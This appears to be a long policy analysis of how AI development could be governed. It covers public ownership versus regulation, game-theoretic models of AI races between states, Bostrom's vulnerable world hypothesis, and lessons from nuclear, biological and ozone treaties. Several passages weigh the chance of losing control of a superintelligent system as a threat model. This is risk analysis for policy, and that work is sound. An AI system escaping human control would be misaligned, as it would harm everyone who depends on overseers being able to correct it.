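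Public ownership adds to a common rule mainly by giving the state control over decisions that nobody specified in advance. A regulator has to describe what a firm must not do, or spot the danger in time to intervene. A public owner can stop a training run because the engineers are uneasy, even if no test has failed and no rule forbids it. This advantage is largest for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. It is smaller if the law already puts evaluators inside the laboratories and lets them halt the work, as some of the 2026 proposals would. If those powers worked as intended, little more than a common rule would be needed domestically. Public ownership would be worth its extra risks only if firms could hide important information from the evaluators, or if the rule was unlikely to last.

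State ownership leaves some of the regulator's difficulties in place. A minister in charge of an AI laboratory would probably know less about it than its engineers, who might be the same people as before and just as eager to release their model. The state would also be supervising itself. Officials can take credit for punishing a private firm after an accident, but they may be slower to publicise an accident at a laboratory they run.

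Central coordination could also reduce growth. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that market economies look better the more weight one gives to the distant future, because small differences in growth compound over time. Venkatesh replies that growth cannot compound forever. He cites a calculation by the philosopher William MacAskill that after 10,000 years of 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Venkatesh also doubts that capitalism deserves all the credit for past growth, and points out that growth has brought weapons of mass destruction as well as modern medicine.

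Taking over one industry would leave most of the economy in private hands, so much of Cowen's argument would not apply. But AI may produce much of future growth, in which case a public laboratory that fell years behind would cause a large economic loss. That loss would be much smaller if people got the same medicines and machines five years late than if they never got them.

### Whether owners would let a rule survive

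Forethought considers it "pretty feasible" to regulate away the bad effects of racing between Western developers. Venkatesh is much less hopeful. He thinks owners will resist taxes and rules that reduce their profits, and will be able to do so while they dominate the economy. They can withhold investment, lobby politicians and fund their campaigns, and they own much of the media. He therefore expects reforms to be hard to pass and keep.

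He accepts that owners do not always win. States have banned child labour and limited pollution despite opposition from business. In his account, this tends to happen when trade unions, social movements or voters push back, and future people belong to none of these groups. This explains well why a danger due in 300 years gets little attention. It is less convincing for a catastrophe that AI might cause within the lifetime of today's voters, who have as much to lose as anyone and can vote on the issue.

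The events of 2026 only partly fit Venkatesh's prediction. The companies policed themselves, and Congress had passed none of the three proposals by early December. But Amodei was asking for a binding law, and the White House was itself a major obstacle. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks rejected Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that rules can end up serving the firms they apply to. If he is right, the industry's influence might produce a law that is strict with newcomers and lenient with the leading firms. Such a law could reduce the number of competitors but do little about the most dangerous models.

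The same difficulty applies to state ownership, as Venkatesh recognises. Owners who would fight an inspection would surely fight harder to keep their companies. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI together would also cost about $3.4 trillion at the valuations Basu reports. So a government too weak to regulate these firms is unlikely to be strong enough to take them over. Venkatesh's own answer is more radical, and he is less confident of it. He suggests economies in which capitalists no longer predominate and so cannot block reforms.

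State ownership may last longer than a rule. Firms can lobby against a rule every year, and a quiet amendment may be enough to weaken it. After a takeover, no private shareholders remain to lobby the government, and selling the industry back is a large, public decision. A government might therefore prefer ownership to regulation after an accident, if it expected public support for action to fade. But a takeover would be just as hard to reverse if the new managers turned out to be reckless.

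## The objection that states race one another

A government that took over its country's AI companies would end the competition between them, but it would still have rivals abroad. Suppose two countries each run a single national project, and either project could finish in two years, or in three with thorough testing. Companies that all want more time can ask their government for a law that binds each of them, but no authority above the two governments could enforce such a law. If taking the extra year alone might leave one country at the other's mercy for decades, its government may hurry, just as a cautious chief executive might.

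The objection applies even when officials are neither greedy nor careless and the government gives full weight to every citizen's life, as supporters of national control hope it will.

### The argument over socialist states

Lovely made his comments on governments and firms in an online discussion of his cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, he introduced the story by describing influential people who would welcome a future run by AI, even one without humans. The story summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity". One reader praised the story but disputed that summary. The reader agreed that capitalist competition speeds up AI and makes safety harder, but doubted that another economic system would do much better.

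The reader's main example was the Soviet Union, which was not capitalist but still built nuclear and biological weapons and spent heavily on missiles, military aircraft and space technology. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its economic output on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did, and the reader saw no sign that it handled dangerous technology more safely. The reader's other example was China, where the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities and provides or directs part of the investment. In the reader's view, China's AI plans have much more to do with security, control, growth and strategic competition than with free markets.

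Lovely replied by citing Chalmers's remark about the pressure on socialist societies to build AGI, though he still found it interesting that all the leading laboratories were corporations. He had seen claims that the Chinese Communist Party cared less about AGI than about narrower tools such as facial recognition, which could help it stay in power, but he had not yet looked into them. The reader later accepted that capitalism probably advances AI faster than other systems do, but thought the difference too small to make the economic system the main issue for existential risk.

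The Soviet example shows that abolishing private profit does not stop a state from building terrible weapons at great expense. It is weaker evidence about AGI, which companies are developing largely because they expect to sell it. A socialist government with no foreign enemies might have little interest in such a product. The relevance of the Cold War therefore depends on whether governments come to see AGI as a weapon.

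### How much of the harm a nation counts

An example with invented figures shows how much of the harm the decision-maker would bear under national control. Suppose a new technology adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of human extinction, and each life is worth $10 million. The expected loss is then $5,000 per person.

| Whose losses the decider counts | People | Expected loss | Share of the world's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
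| A company's shareholders | 5 million | $25 billion | 0.06 per cent |
| A nation's citizens | 340 million | $1.7 trillion | 4 per cent |
| Everyone now alive | 8.2 billion | $41 trillion | 100 per cent |

National control reduces the externality but does not remove it. The national government counts 68 times as much harm as the company does. Yet if the technology were worth $2 trillion to the country, the government would still release it, even though people in other countries would bear an expected loss of about $39 trillion.

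A real government may value its citizens' lives at less than $10 million each. American agencies spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, according to *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), a podcast interview with a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. At that rate, the death of all Americans would be a loss of $1,300 trillion, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of it would be an expected loss of $650 billion. A government that applied its usual standards would still turn down many projects that a company would accept.

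The table's largest omission is future people. If humanity would otherwise have 100 billion descendants, and their lives count equally, the expected loss rises by $500 trillion and the government's $1.7 trillion is only 0.3 per cent of the total. The table also leaves out the technology's benefits abroad and catastrophes short of extinction.

Counting future people would not necessarily make a state more cautious. In an online debate with Shulman about economic growth and existential risk, one participant guessed that the United States would spend perhaps ten times as much on reducing existential risk if it cared about foreigners as much as Americans, and many orders of magnitude more if it stopped discounting the future. Shulman answered that concern for the distant future also makes it more tempting to control that future. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists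 called for a preemptive war, partly because they feared totalitarianism in the long run.

The example also leaves out rivals. A government deciding whether to wait should count only the danger that waiting would remove. If a foreign project will release the same technology next month regardless, waiting saves almost none of the $1.7 trillion.

### Fear of another state's victory

A government that loses a race may fear for its country's independence, whereas the owners of a company that loses may see it go bankrupt but still live under the same laws. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine this fear in the case of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They write that someone who thinks the United States should race to build it must believe that the first country to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage,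 and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Such a government would race even if it had no wish to conquer anybody.

The military advantage would have to be extraordinary. Katzke and Futerman think such an advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The leader would also have to be able to stop a nuclear-armed enemy from retaliating, because otherwise the enemy could still deter an attack, as nuclear powers do now.

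They give an example of a state that builds superintelligence even though it knows that doing so might end humanity. The United States believes that if it builds the system, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, they build, because the risk of disaster is 10 per cent if they build and 20 per cent if they hold back.

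The same decision is much worse for everyone else. Suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States held back, the chance of a catastrophe for humanity would be 10 per cent of 20 per cent, or 2 per cent. By building, the United States halves the risk to itself but multiplies the risk to humanity by five. Katzke and Futerman contrast this choice with the view of the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere.

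Wealth might not weaken states' motive to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) uses an economic model to suggest that richer societies would spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Shulman objected that the model treats humanity as making one collective decision, and that on this assumption nobody would build nuclear arsenals. He argued that fear of conquest can drive a country to develop dangerous technology however rich it becomes.

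Profit is also a motive to build even when no rival is racing, because a company would still want the income from a new product. A state that cared only about defending itself would have much less reason to build a dangerous system if it were sure that nobody else would, but that assurance is hard to get.

Secrecy makes that harder. Companies guard their research but have to show their products to customers, while a military project can hide almost everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what the systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about which of them is ahead. They may also fall into a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself alarm the other.

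Public statements can add to rival states' alarm. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Chinese and Russian officials could reasonably take as a threat. In September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A foreign official who believed him would find it hard to recommend another year of testing.

### The "suicide region"

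Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that a bigger catastrophe may do nothing to deter such a race. His model has two states, either of which could deploy AGI. If it works safely, the first to deploy wins most of its value. If it goes wrong, both states suffer the same loss. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

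where V is the value of safe AGI, π is the chance that it is safe, D is each state's loss in a catastrophe, I is the leader's cost of building the system, and S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. Tan expects S to be close to zero because the winner could dominate the loser economically and militarily.

A state would rather lead than follow if the first payoff is larger than the second. Both contain the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out of the comparison. What remains is the condition

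V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and the size of the catastrophe is no longer in it.

Suppose that AGI is worth $5 trillion to the leader and nothing to the follower, costs $1 trillion to build, and has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cost each state $100 trillion. The leader expects to lose $6.5 trillion, which is its expected gain of $4.5 trillion minus the $1 trillion building cost and a $10 trillion expected loss from catastrophe. The follower expects to lose $10 trillion. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but if one of them is going to, each would rather be the one that does.

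With these figures, a state would choose to lead whenever AGI was worth more than about $1.1 trillion, although leading has a positive expected payoff only above $12.2 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the top of the range would rise to about $112 trillion and the bottom would not change. Even with the original figures, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until AGI was worth about $23 trillion.

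The result depends on a strong condition: the winner must take nearly everything, a catastrophe must hurt both sides equally, and waiting must not stop the rival. The last part matters most. In the example, a government that waits loses $10 trillion only because the other government deploys anyway. Suppose instead that the rival might not deploy if the government waits, and that both sides get zero if nobody deploys. Waiting is then better if the rival is less than 65 per cent likely to deploy.

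Tan contrasts his result with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that can retaliate after an attack gives its enemy a reason to wait rather than strike first. A more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In his AGI race, the country that waits has no such protection.

Tan also discusses a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In its model, both sides can hold back if the danger from AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan says their model covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to press on. The two results are compatible, but they suggest very different policies. If Tan is right about the present situation, frightening both governments will not help unless it also changes what each expects the other to do.

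Fear of a rival's system can make the race worse. If a government thinks its own system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 per cent, letting the rival deploy first costs it an expected $20 trillion in the example. It would then deploy AGI that was worth nothing to it, losing $11 trillion, to prevent the rival from going first. Both governments could believe this about each other. Tan's examples of such reasoning come from the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Musk, so it tempts companies as well as states.

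A large lead can take a country out of the suicide region. If its government knew that the rival could not deploy anything for two years, it could spend much of that time on testing. Tan accepts this, but warns that the country behind might rush out an unsafe system once it learned that the leader was nearly ready. His analysis compares payoffs at the moment of deployment, so it applies more to the final stage of the race than to the years of development before it.

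Tan suggests either requiring the leader to post a deposit, which it would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system, or splitting the prize between the leader and the follower. A national regulator could demand a deposit from a company, although no company could afford the full amount in his model, which is twice the loss that one state would suffer. Nobody can demand a deposit from the American and Chinese governments. They could agree to share the prize, but in the example the follower would need about 48 per cent of it before the leader would wait as long as the planner would. A winner that could dominate the loser might also be able to break the agreement.

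### Whether racing serves a state's own interests

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that racing is bad even for the country most likely to win. They accept much of what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI may come soon and could allow one country to dominate the others. But they list several routes to catastrophe besides AI that pursues the wrong goals. A tyrant could gain control of even a perfectly obedient system, or a frightened rival could start a war to prevent its completion.

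Racing would also waste some of the safety research meant to make it tolerable. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger help little if the government feels unable to stop development. New laws and international agreements also take time, and faster computers do not speed them up much.

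These dangers do not settle the matter on their own, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables show. They represent the case for racing as a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. To account for the extra danger, they lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better reply to either choice, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

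Their argument therefore also depends on a country being able to influence whether its opponent races. With the lowered payoffs, holding back is better if it raises the chance of the rival's restraint by more than one third, though they warn against putting much weight on the exact numbers. It is hard to know in advance whether American restraint would have that large an effect on China, or Chinese restraint on the United States.

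Katzke and Futerman argue that racing alone is so dangerous that states do not face a prisoner's dilemma. In their payoff table, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races. Each country therefore does best by matching the other's choice. They call this a trust dilemma. With their numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

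Katzke and Futerman think that a country racing alone to build superintelligence could provoke a war, lose control of the system, or fall under the power of the few people who ran it. If superintelligence would give one country power over all the others, its nuclear-armed rivals might bomb its data centres or attack them with computer viruses before the system was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid such an attack. The rivals might not understand the technology's importance, but then the country would have no need to race them. The country might hide the project, but its energy use, chip purchases and huge data centres would be hard to conceal. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, in which case the race would be close and nobody would have time for safety.

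Spying creates a similar problem. If rivals can steal the research, they can keep up with the leader, as the Soviet Union did partly through leaks from the Manhattan Project. If they cannot, they have more reason to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five levels of protection against theft, while stopping the most capable states would require the fifth.

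The prize may also be smaller than governments imagine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country with the thirtieth generation of some future AI might dominate one with the fifteenth, but not one with the twenty-ninth. Military strength also depends on how many weapons a country can manufacture, and factories take time to build. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If these doubts are justified, a country that finishes second has much less to fear, and Tan's assumption that the winner takes nearly everything is wrong.

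These arguments give governments good reason for restraint, but they are less reliable as a prediction that governments will show it. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed, but a president who underestimated the danger could start a race that was bad for the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American crash programme might push it into racing. They might be wrong, since a secret Chinese programme could look much the same from outside, but this uncertainty is a reason not to assume that a race is already unavoidable.

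### Bargaining between a few states

Two governments can negotiate with each other, but the eight billion people whom a careless AI firm could harm are too many to negotiate with it. Katzke and Futerman think that only well-resourced states with control over chips, data centres and laboratories could build the first superintelligence, namely the United States, working with its allies, and perhaps China.

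In the earlier example, a deal that counted both countries' citizens would cover about 1.74 billion people and an expected loss of $8.7 trillion. That is 21 per cent of the world's loss, compared with the 4 per cent that the United States would count alone, and the rest would still fall on countries outside the deal. But Shulman argues that bargaining among the parties alive today would secure almost all the benefits of safety, because most of those benefits come from not investing in destruction. On his view, two selfish governments could make the world much safer as long as they could strike a deal and keep it.

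Nuclear rivals have sometimes agreed on shared dangers. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement that aimed to remove the incentives for a nuclear first strike. Such agreements are rare, though. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who blame the difficulty of verification, since inspectors who can confirm that a country is keeping its promise may also learn its military secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention another obstacle, that a country close to AGI may be unable to convince others that it will not use the system to dominate them.

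### Ordinary carelessness

The participant who debated the future with Shulman doubted that arms races were the main danger, and worried a bit more that AI and biotechnology firms and their regulators routinely tolerate mistakes for the sake of profit, but did not hold this view firmly. If it is correct, national control could prevent a good deal of harm even while states remained rivals. A laboratory that skips a safety check to save money may give its country no military advantage, so the government could require the check without falling behind other states.

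Shulman disagreed, arguing that the threats from biotechnology come from violence, and that a rational world government would consider even a 1 per cent chance of destroying society reason enough to delay a dangerous AI system and spend immense sums on making it safe. If governments judged risks that well, they would not let firms endanger the world for small profits, and the large remaining problem would be conflict between countries. But he admitted that real governments fall well short of this. In his view, American policy on the coronavirus failed to serve the country's interests or even the re-election hopes of the politicians responsible for it. A government that fails in this way might also fail to restrain a careless AI company, even with no foreign rival close behind.

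## The case for worldwide coordination

If firms take too much risk and states also race one another, an authority over one country's firms covers too few developers. A limit has to bind every country that could otherwise win the race, though that may be far fewer than all countries. If only the United States and China could build a dangerous AI system in the next few years, an agreement between those two would be enough for now, but it would have to include others as they caught up.

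### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), states this position in its most general form. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

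The world is in that condition while three things hold. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with one another when their security is at stake. And motives vary widely, so that many people and governments follow their own interests and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Devastation on this scale need not be an existential catastrophe, but he thinks it is bad enough to outweigh many objections to drastic political change.

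Policing within countries could prevent some catastrophes, but not those caused by a race between states. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, hundreds of people might each destroy a city, and only extremely effective policing would stop them. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whichever superpower struck first would survive almost unharmed. Perfect control over citizens would not help there, because the governments themselves would be the danger. It might even make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have relied on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Bostrom groups a race to superintelligence with this Cold War example.

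He also alters the history of the Manhattan Project to show how rivalry can cause an accident even when the risk is known. Suppose its physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead with the test because they feared that Hitler would not wait.

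Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warns against designing policy around extreme and very unlikely cases. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. On this view, it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as weak as it is. Nielsen thinks much of the disagreement about existential risk depends on which of the two hypotheses people believe.

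Hanson's objection counts more against a permanent authority over all technology than against a treaty on a single technology. A government could believe that no technology destroys civilization by default and still conclude that a race to superintelligence is too dangerous. Bostrom's best reason for building a general authority in advance is that negotiations can take decades, while a new technology may arrive with little warning. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, yet they disarmed only partly, and the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of a worldwide authority, including the danger of world tyranny, and leaves open whether it would be desirable overall.

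### Three designs

Proposals for worldwide control of AI differ in who would hold the power. Katzke and Futerman mention a global moratorium and a single international project. They contrast international cooperation with the plan for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence first and use the advantage to protect itself.

| Design | Who decides | Who checks | What happens to a defector |
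|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that caps development | Governments, by agreement | Inspectors, and each side's satellites and spies | Other members impose sanctions, resume development or, at the extreme, attack |
| One international project | A board that the member states appoint | Staff from several countries inside the project, inspectors outside it | It loses its share of the results and faces the same penalties as under a treaty |
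| Dominance by one state or alliance | The dominant power | Its own intelligence services | The dominant power forces it to stop |

A treaty capping computing power would disrupt existing arrangements least, because companies and national laboratories could keep working below the cap. But the cap would need constant revision. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given model each year, then after five years an unchanged cap would allow a model that had originally needed 32 times the capped amount.

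An international project would weaken the motive to race, since its members would share whatever it produced. It would still need a treaty, because it would achieve little if a member could secretly run its own project with scientists trained at the shared one. The members would also have to agree on a location, which matters because the host country's soldiers would be closest to the computers if the agreement broke down.

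Dominance is the least attractive design to everyone except the dominant power, but Bostrom points out that it would satisfy his argument in theory. A superpower strong enough to impose a safety scheme on the whole world in an emergency could act faster than negotiators, but nobody could force it to follow the scheme itself. And a country that tried to become dominant by building superintelligence first would be taking part in the race that the scheme is meant to prevent.

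Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed in 2025 that rival powers could restrain one another without any shared authority. Each would threaten to sabotage any rival's project aimed at superintelligence, first with covert operations and cyberattacks, and with missiles as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow development for a while, but they doubt the slowdown would last, because algorithms can improve without huge data centres. If data centres also became hard to hack, missiles would be the only option left, and a government might fire them at the wrong building. Every government would also need to know that the others regarded such a project as intolerable. The threat might therefore give governments time to negotiate a treaty, but relying on it instead of a treaty would be dangerous.

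### Four attempts at international control

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium to the plants that made bomb material. The plan was close to the single-project design. An earlier American report had argued that inspectors alone could not police national plants, because the same plant could supply a power station or a bomb. The authority would also inspect for secret work, and Baruch insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

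The two sides could not agree on who should go first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and it tested two bombs in the Pacific that July. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls, and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Bostrom notes that most of the Manhattan Project's scientists had favoured international control, but by then they had little say over policy.

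The failure also counts against the case for dominance, because the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons for four years and still did not impose international control. It had only a handful of bombs in 1946, though, and supporters of dominance might reply that superintelligence would give its owner far more power. The same quarrel could arise over an AI treaty. A cap agreed today would preserve the American lead, and China would want something in return.

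Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 kept their arsenals and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the nuclear material that these other members declare and check that none has gone missing.

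In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave each country some assurance that its neighbours were not building bombs, though the number also stayed low because bombs are expensive and American allies could rely on American ones.

Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency have failed in two ways. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and its full extent came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers, including access to undeclared sites, which many countries have since granted. In North Korea, inspectors found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. Other governments had 14 years' warning but did not stop North Korea,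 which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weaker precedent for AI than its membership of some 190 states suggests. It slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries but did not end the race between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose combined arsenals kept growing until the world total reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. A treaty against an AI race would have to restrain the leaders in AI first.

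The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applied the same rules to the leading powers as to other members. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme mainly from scientists who defected from 1989 onwards. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Talks on adding inspections broke down in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

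President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, but the Soviet programme did not shrink. Restraint by one side does not reliably produce restraint by the other. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspectors, American officials had no convincing way to show that they weren't. Inspections might still have missed the Soviet programme, since a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

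The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clear success. It limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Richer countries at first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Countries report their own production and trade, and scientists independently measure the gases in the atmosphere. Members restrict trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a fund helps poorer members pay for the change. Every country in the United Nations has joined, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals the protocol covers.

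In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries declared almost no production. Researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. The violation continued for years but did little lasting damage, partly because the ozone layer responds to total emissions and one illegal factory adds only a little.

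### Which of these AI resembles

If superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, a party that cheated successfully could gain more than it could have by breaking any of the three treaties that came into force, and the others might never get a chance to respond. A secret CFC factory, for example, would have brought its owner profit but not the power to conquer anyone. Affordable substitutes for CFCs also became available. Governments could perhaps allow narrower AI for medicine and industry as a partial substitute for superintelligence, but that would not satisfy a government that wanted military supremacy.

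AI has some of the features that made other technologies easier to control. Few organisations can train the most advanced models, and Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. Controlling a scarce input has mattered a good deal with nuclear weapons. Nielsen recounts that the American bomb designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb was frighteningly simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium. Nielsen adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty controls the distribution of plutonium.

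A trained model is easier to copy than plutonium. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons can mislead policymakers, because much of the harm from AI would come from people using models maliciously after companies release them. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of such a general capability. Inspectors who count chips could help prevent the training of a new model, but they could do little about one that thousands of people had already downloaded.

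If dangerous models also became cheap to train, the risk would come from anyone with a computer rather than from a handful of states. Bostrom's answer to dangers of this kind is surveillance so thorough that he imagines people wearing cameras and microphones around their necks. A treaty between the leading states would then have to require each of them to monitor its own population, and a state that refused, perhaps to protect privacy, could endanger the others. People who fear such a world therefore have a strong reason to want limits while training still requires enormous data centres.

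### How much trust a treaty needs

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about a treaty because they think states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In such a dilemma, verification can be enough to get both sides to hold back because it changes what each believes about the other, even though it doesn't change what either gains or loses.

How sure a government has to be depends on what it would gain by racing alone. Let A be the value of mutual restraint, B of racing alone, C of holding back alone and D of a mutual race. A government does better by holding back if the chance that its rival complies is greater than

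(D − C) / ((A − B) + (D − C))

Katzke and Futerman value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, restraint alone at 0 and both sides racing at 1. With these values, a government does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 11 per cent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent, and at 2.1 it would be 91 per cent. A government that sees racing alone as nearly as good as mutual restraint therefore needs far better inspections to justify holding back than one that thinks racing would be a disaster.

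Suppose a government initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be complying or running a secret project. Inspectors who would find such a project 80 per cent of the time find nothing. The chance that the rival is complying rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 per cent, which is enough if the government needs 50 per cent but not if it needs 91 per cent. A second clean inspection would raise the figure to 96 per cent, but only if it could find what the first had missed. Repeated visits to Iraq's declared sites could not detect a programme at undeclared ones.

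### Checking without giving secrets away

Better inspections also run into an obstacle to arms control that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security tradeoff. To confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, inspectors may need to see what its chips are doing. They could learn training methods in the process, and the inspected country might lose its lead as a result.

According to Vaynman and Volpe, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, the tradeoff is mildest when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and when it is not spread through the economy and the armed forces. AI in general does badly on both counts, and Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty covering all of it to succeed. They are more optimistic about a treaty limited to superintelligence, which nobody uses yet. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which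 governments can spot by satellite without entering them. Governments could keep the computers used for training separate from those that run military systems, so that inspecting the training computers would reveal little about the military ones. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further evidence.

The weak point is that a superintelligence project is hard to tell from an ordinary commercial one. A satellite can show that a company has built a huge data centre, but not whether the company is training a better office assistant or a system that could design its own successor. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Inspectors would then need to inspect a larger number of ordinary data centres, where the risk of leaks is greatest. Rendall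 and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help to monitor agreements, though both sides would have to trust that AI.

Katzke and Futerman expect little need for enforcement. They argue that once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be, fear of the resulting conflict may be enough to deter them. They contrast this with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong, perhaps with penalties for quite small violations, and they find few concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions. North Korea's nuclear programme supports their view, since the country built a bomb despite years of sanctions and the opposition of its neighbours and the great powers.

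### What governments were willing to do in late 2026

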